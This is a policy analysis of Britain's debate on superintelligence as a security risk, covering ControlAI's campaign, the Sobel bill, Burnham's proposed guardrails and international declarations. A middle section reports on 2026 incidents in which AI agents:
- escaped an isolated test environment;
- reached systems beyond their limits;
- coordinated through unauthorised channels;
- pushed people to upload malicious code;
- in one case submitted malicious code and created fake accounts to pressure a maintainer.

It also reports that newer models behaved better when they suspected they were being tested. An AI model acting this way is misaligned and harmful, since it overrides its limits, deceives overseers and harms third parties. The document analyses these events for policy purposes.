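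Hassabis risks little by making this offer while there is no sign that everyone else will agree. But the offer does support the case for a treaty. If several companies would like to slow down but fear that their rivals will not, only an agreement that binds all of them can meet his condition. A British law would not meet it, because it would bind DeepMind and leave OpenAI free in California.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to use it. Such warnings support the case for recognition, but they don't commit companies to stopping. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act on the same day in September that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their US bill. UN action could be much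 milder than a ban.

In a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, a supporter of prohibition accused company leaders of now preferring to "cloud the issue" in the hope of avoiding regulation. The writer wanted governments to prevent superintelligence rather than wait for the industry to stop.

Smaller companies have different worries. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative who co-founded an alliance of more than 200 small British AI businesses, told peers on 3 February that Britain was in a "global battle". He praised the government's "proportionate" approach to regulation but passed on those businesses' complaint that they could not win government contracts. A ban on superintelligence would not directly affect most of them, since they use AI for ordinary commercial purposes. It would affect them more if the rules on hacking or automated research also covered the models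 they buy.

### Doubts about extinction

Ranger also claimed that most experts expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Leong had mentioned 2030 minutes earlier. Even on Ranger's dates, superintelligence would arrive within most voters' lifetimes. That would be too far off for the National Risk Register, which looks no more than five years ahead, but it would suit the government's separate analysis of long-term risks.

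Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has a more technical reason for doubt. As Tarassenko summarised it for the Lords, LeCun thinks that language is only a small part of intelligence and that the real world is too messy to learn from text, so superintelligence is a long way off and will not come from large language models. If he is right, a ban aimed at today's models might restrict the wrong technology. But his argument is about how and when superintelligence might be built, and a different approach could still produce a dangerous system.

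In Google DeepMind's five-level scheme, Tarassenko placed general AI at the first level, roughly equal to an unskilled person. That judgement was already harsh in January, and it does not describe the frontier models of December 2026.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and organisations had to learn how to use them. They expect hospitals and banks to adopt even a brilliant model slowly. They also distinguish intelligence from power. A clever system, they argue, can do little damage if people limit what it can reach, watch what it does and keep other systems ready to stop it.

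Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's abilities to improve faster than their effects on society, so better models do not by themselves refute them. The OpenAI incident is a more useful test, though it can support either side. The agent could do harm without a hospital or bank adopting it first, and its developer took a week to notice. But Hugging Face detected and contained it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope ordinary security could. The dispute is over whether such defences would still work against a system much better at hacking than the people running them.

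Narayan sounded rather like them in February, when he told the human rights committee that AI was not "some radically new magical thing". On 1 October he complained about "doomerism" in Westminster and sought a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Eleven days later he said that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". The phrase may have been only rhetoric, but it makes it harder for the government to rely on doubts about whether superintelligence is possible.

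The risk estimates that supporters quote are also less reliable than they seem. Strasburger told the Lords that in a 2022 survey most AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. These answers are educated guesses about something that has never happened. Still, Markham, who opposes a one-sided moratorium, called a risk of about 10% "pretty significant", and a government would be unlikely to ignore even a 1% chance of losing the country.

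Other critics think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers made this objection in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They wanted regulators to focus on exploited workers, copied data and the power of large companies. Narayan has made a milder version of this complaint. He told the human rights committee that the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park had been an "insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risks, and welcomed the shift towards child safety and violence against women.

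Present harms are real. Breese gives the example of a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have led to fighting. Parliament's time is limited, so a long government bill on superintelligence might delay one on something else. But official recognition would take hardly any time in Parliament. The campaign statement also asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, including those on sale today. The objection is stronger against a separate law on superintelligence that leaves existing models alone.

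### Could calling it a security risk make things worse?

The last objection is to recognition itself. When leaders present an issue as a threat to survival, scholars of international relations call it "securitisation". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) how this can take the issue out of ordinary politics and justify secrecy and emergency powers. If the government treated superintelligence this way, intelligence officials might make decisions that Parliament now debates in public.

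In one small example, ministers narrowed their view of which AI risks mattered when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Narayan told the human rights committee that the name changed because AI increasingly had implications for national security. When ministers announced the change, they also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

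Recognition might also encourage an arms race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes careful discussion harder and gives countries a reason to cut corners on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry that confining powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and leave everyone depending on those organisations not to fail.

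Supporters can reply that the race has already started. Trump talks about winning superintelligence, and Narayan told the human rights committee that "hard material power" increasingly depends on a country's position in AI. Recognising the danger of losing control might even weaken the case for racing, because governments would see that the winner would be in danger too. The Sobel draft follows this logic and would forbid the British state from building superintelligence.

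The history of nuclear weapons partly supports both sides. Hunt cited the disarmament treaty of the 1980s as proof that rivals can agree when both feel threatened. But they agreed only after four decades of treating nuclear weapons as a security matter, during which they built tens of thousands of them.

Much would therefore depend on what the government recognised. A statement that superintelligence will decide which country dominates the world would encourage rivals to build it faster. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asks nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That describes a danger all countries share and gives none of them a reason to build superintelligence first.

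## How far governments have moved and what the evidence shows

Andy Burnham's warning in November 2026 came after a summer in which several AI agents did things their operators had not intended. An agent is a model that uses digital tools to carry out a task with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute all reported such incidents.

### Do present systems show the threat?

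Early reports of the attack on Hugging Face described a single OpenAI agent. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Dame Chi Onwurah of the Commons technology committee described several agents that had got past their limits by communicating through an unauthorised message board. According to Ahmed, another company, Modal, knew of attempts to compromise users of its platforms.

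Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, gave Parliament an account of all the incidents together on 7 September. In each case, people set an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. Across the incidents, agents:

- got round technical controls, in one case by exploiting an unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment
- reached real-world systems that they were not supposed to reach
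- set up their own channels to coordinate with other agents, in one case hundreds of them over several days
- tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code

Narayan told MPs that all the incidents arose in testing or development. In some cases the testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, misconfigured the environment or set a task that the agent could not complete as instructed. Some had told the model it was in a simulation, and it kept treating the real internet as part of that simulation. The minister concluded that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

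This is plausible, but less reassuring than it sounds. The AI Security Institute employs some of the government's best specialists and still had an incident of its own. Narayan also said that the organisations the agents affected had all met their countries' cyber security standards. So the failure to take precautions lay mainly with whoever was running the agents, and British law does little to make developers take them. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists enforceable containment among ten gaps in regulation.

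The simulation may not explain much either. The AI Security Institute published a follow-up in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During the original test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

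None of these systems was superintelligent, and each agent was trying to finish a job people had given it. Narayan did not describe any agent resisting being switched off. On Apollo Research's scale of severity, the incidents look like "deviation", the mildest kind of loss of control. They are good evidence that a capable agent can break its limits while pursuing an ordinary goal, but much weaker evidence for Alex Sobel's prediction that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown and copy itself.

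The central question is whether containment will keep up as models improve. In May the AI Security Institute found that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than a fivefold increase each year. The newest models were ahead of that trend. Narayan accepted that if capabilities advance faster than the means of controlling them, "this could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security".

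Developers could test the minister's reading by applying the official security advice in full and letting successive models try to escape. If the stronger models kept failing, the summer's incidents would look like carelessness. A single escape from a properly secured environment would be far more worrying than anything that happened in 2026. Even repeated successful containment would leave some doubt about superintelligence, because developers can't test a system that doesn't exist.

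### What the AI Security Institute told the prime minister

By the end of November, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, had written to the prime minister, Burnham, to warn about the pace of AI development and the growing risks. Burnham asked them to publish the letter. They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was self-reported evidence that this was speeding up development. Their main conclusion was that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they said they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

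They also told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is not evidence that the techniques will fail. An aviation regulator without reliable evidence that an aircraft was safe would refuse to license it, but would not conclude that it was going to crash.

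De Zoete and Burnikell added that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, a government that waits for proof may lose its chance to act. But their warning is hard to disprove, because they expect clear evidence to be lacking beforehand. The government could make this easier to settle by deciding in advance what would count as a sharp acceleration, such as AI agents taking over most of the design of new models. It would then need the companies to disclose the relevant figures.

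Burnham also told MPs that AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. The attack is further evidence that AI is a security risk, but people may well have been directing the tools, so it is weak evidence about the risk of losing control of AI.

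### Has Britain recognised the risk?

Burnham gave his evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said AI could soon improve itself with nobody directing it, and that people might neither fully understand the changes nor be sure of controlling them. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed four international "guardrails":

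- **Human control:** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts should be able to verify that developers are managing the risks.
- **Misuse:** developers should build AI as a "force for good" and keep it away from "bad actors".

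Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He admitted the world could not wait until then to act, and said the outlook was "not all doom".

Other governments had already made a similar appeal on 21 September, when leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They said that frontier AI poses "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed" and that AI must remain under human control. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to explore an international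 institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds.

Britain did not sign the call when it came out, and Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported pressure on the government to join. The United States, China, France, Japan and India did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). One plausible reason for Britain's absence is that Burnham was presenting the country as an "honest broker" between the powers. He used the phrase at the United Nations that week, hours after Donald Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

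Seven weeks later Britain did sign the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories include nine governments, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for managing risks from frontier models, including those from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", and credited the September call with helping to lay the groundwork. Developers committed to being able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, when the summer's incidents happened. But the declaration has no deadline or penalty, and the United States, China and Google did not sign it.

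The wording of these texts shows how close the government has come to the campaign's position:

| Text | Superintelligence | Extinction | Ban | Main claim about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign statement | Yes | Yes, as a warning from others | No | Superintelligence "would compromise" national and global security |
| Narayan, 7 September | No | No | No | Significant risk to national security if capabilities outrun control |
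| Leaders' call, 21 September (Britain absent) | No | No | No | Serious risks to safety and security without proper management |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November (Britain signed) | No | No | No | Loss of control is one of the risks to manage |
| Burnham, 30 November | Not in reported remarks | Not in reported remarks | Not in reported remarks | The world is nearing a "dangerous tipping point" |

Ministers have sometimes avoided the word "superintelligence" even when asked about it directly. In September, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park asked about international regulation to reduce the dangers of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield replied that AI's "rapidly advancing capabilities also bring serious risks". In October, the minister Narayan spoke of an "age of super intelligence" but did not call it a threat.

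Britain has therefore recognised loss of control as a risk, in a signed international text and in the prime minister's own words, but it has not recognised superintelligence by name. How much this matters depends on what recognition is meant to achieve. An AI that builds its successors beyond human control is very close to what ControlAI fears, whatever ministers call it. If governments took Burnham's principle of human control literally, nobody would be allowed to build a superintelligent system until they knew how to control it. But he has proposed no law to enforce the principle, and none of the reports describes the compact as binding. In July, Digit.fyi had reported that his foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, would argue for binding international guardrails.

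Officially using the word "superintelligence" would also change very little by itself. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in October 2023 that in the most extreme cases humanity could completely lose control of the kind of AI that people call superintelligence. Within days, Britain hosted the Bletchley Park summit and launched what became the AI Security Institute, but no binding regulation followed. The institute's US counterpart now has "Super Intelligence" in its official name, while Trump says the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

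A clear entry in the next national security strategy or risk register would settle the matter, as would a minister's yes or no when asked whether superintelligence threatens national security. The compact is a less promising test, because the G20 normally works by consensus and Trump could refuse to sign. The other members could still go ahead without the United States, as they did when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025.

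### What happened to the Sobel bill

Stan reported that the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. No report of a debate or vote appears to have been published, probably because MPs never reached the bill. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but does not guarantee the bill any time afterwards. Such bills wait behind others on a few Fridays each year, and when time runs out a single MP can block one by shouting "object".

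On 30 November the government promised to amend a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to commit ministers to reviewing whether the new cyber rules should cover government services. This falls far short of the emergency shutdown power that Sobel had tried to add to the same bill in March. The business committee seems more sympathetic to a shutdown power, since its list of ten gaps includes the lack of a "power to stop". Its members also said without qualification that frontier models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks", whereas de Zoete and Burnikell had said only that they believed this might happen.

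### Did the campaign cause any of this?

The best evidence for ControlAI's influence is timing. On 11 September, more than 70 parliamentarians asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 22 September he was saying he would. But the presidency was an obvious opportunity for any prime minister interested in AI, and world leaders gathering at the United Nations that week had the Finnish and Norwegian call to consider.

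The only detailed evaluation of the campaign cannot settle this, because it covers only recruitment and stops in May 2026. lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns on number of supporters, speed of recruitment, staff size and starting advantages, and found that ControlAI was the fastest or among the fastest, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign.

That seems broadly right for speed, though the ranking depends on whether one counts only MPs. ControlAI gained nearly eight supporters a month, about three of them MPs. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began campaigning for a climate law in 2005, gained almost ten a month, all of them MPs, but had perhaps five times as many people working on Parliament.

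The evaluators also rate ControlAI's request as a "high" level of commitment, for which their example is public support for specific legislation. This rating is generous, because the campaign statement asks for binding regulation without naming a bill, and a Labour MP who signs it is repeating a manifesto promise. The evaluators chose the comparison campaigns themselves and describe all of them as well known and relatively successful, which makes ControlAI's performance more impressive. But they also call further funding for ControlAI among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, and sign-ups aren't enough evidence for that claim. They acknowledge that they don't yet know whether parliamentary support will lead to policy. The Big Ask had a government climate bill in the Queen's Speech 18 months after its launch, while ControlAI, after about two years, has a private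 member's bill that the government opposes.

The summer's incidents explain the government's shift more directly. Narayan gave them as a reason for the September statement, which came the day before Sobel introduced the bill. Burnham relied on the AI Security Institute's letter. Two days before giving evidence to MPs, he had also asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind how worried they were. He told the MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July. By then, ControlAI had been briefing politicians for well over a year. The House of Lords Library found that both current and previous governments had already acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI.

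Comparing countries adds little evidence that ControlAI's campaign influenced governments. The group briefs legislators in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, but of those four countries' leaders, only Canada's and Germany's signed the September call. Norway and Finland, whose leaders launched the call, are not among the countries where lgonza reports that ControlAI works. Four countries are too few to prove much, but governments were able to reach similar conclusions without the group.

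ControlAI probably changed the debate in Parliament more than it changed the government's position. It drafted the bill and supplied many of the arguments that MPs and peers now put to ministers, who have to answer them. But the government adopted the language of its own institute and of other world leaders, and it rejected the proposal that was most distinctively ControlAI's. Internal drafts, briefing papers or testimony from officials could show that ControlAI had more influence than this, but lgonza's planned follow-ups on public awareness, journalists and grassroots groups would not.

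### Public opinion and press coverage

Ahmed writes that public support is "high" but cites no poll. A YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, which ControlAI commissioned in January 2025, found that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. The 60% figure is more informative than the 87%, because few people would say they oppose safety. However, ControlAI is a campaign group, and the poll took place well before the incidents of 2026. It also did not measure whether people would give up faster medical research for a ban, or whether the issue would affect their vote.

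Press coverage has often been sympathetic. Ahmed's column in Fortune compared humanity to a frog that does not notice the water getting hotter, and treated artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as nearly the same thing. Perrigo's TIME article *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), published the day Sobel introduced the bill, linked it to growing fears of systems escaping human control. Campaigners have been less satisfied than journalists. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on extreme risks from AI, welcomed the September call as one of several "excellent first steps". In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

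Both sides of the debate have criticised lobbying. Narayan has complained of "doomerism" at Westminster, while Onwurah's letter of 4 September raised a concern about the industry's influence. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever make someone in that position choose between the two roles.
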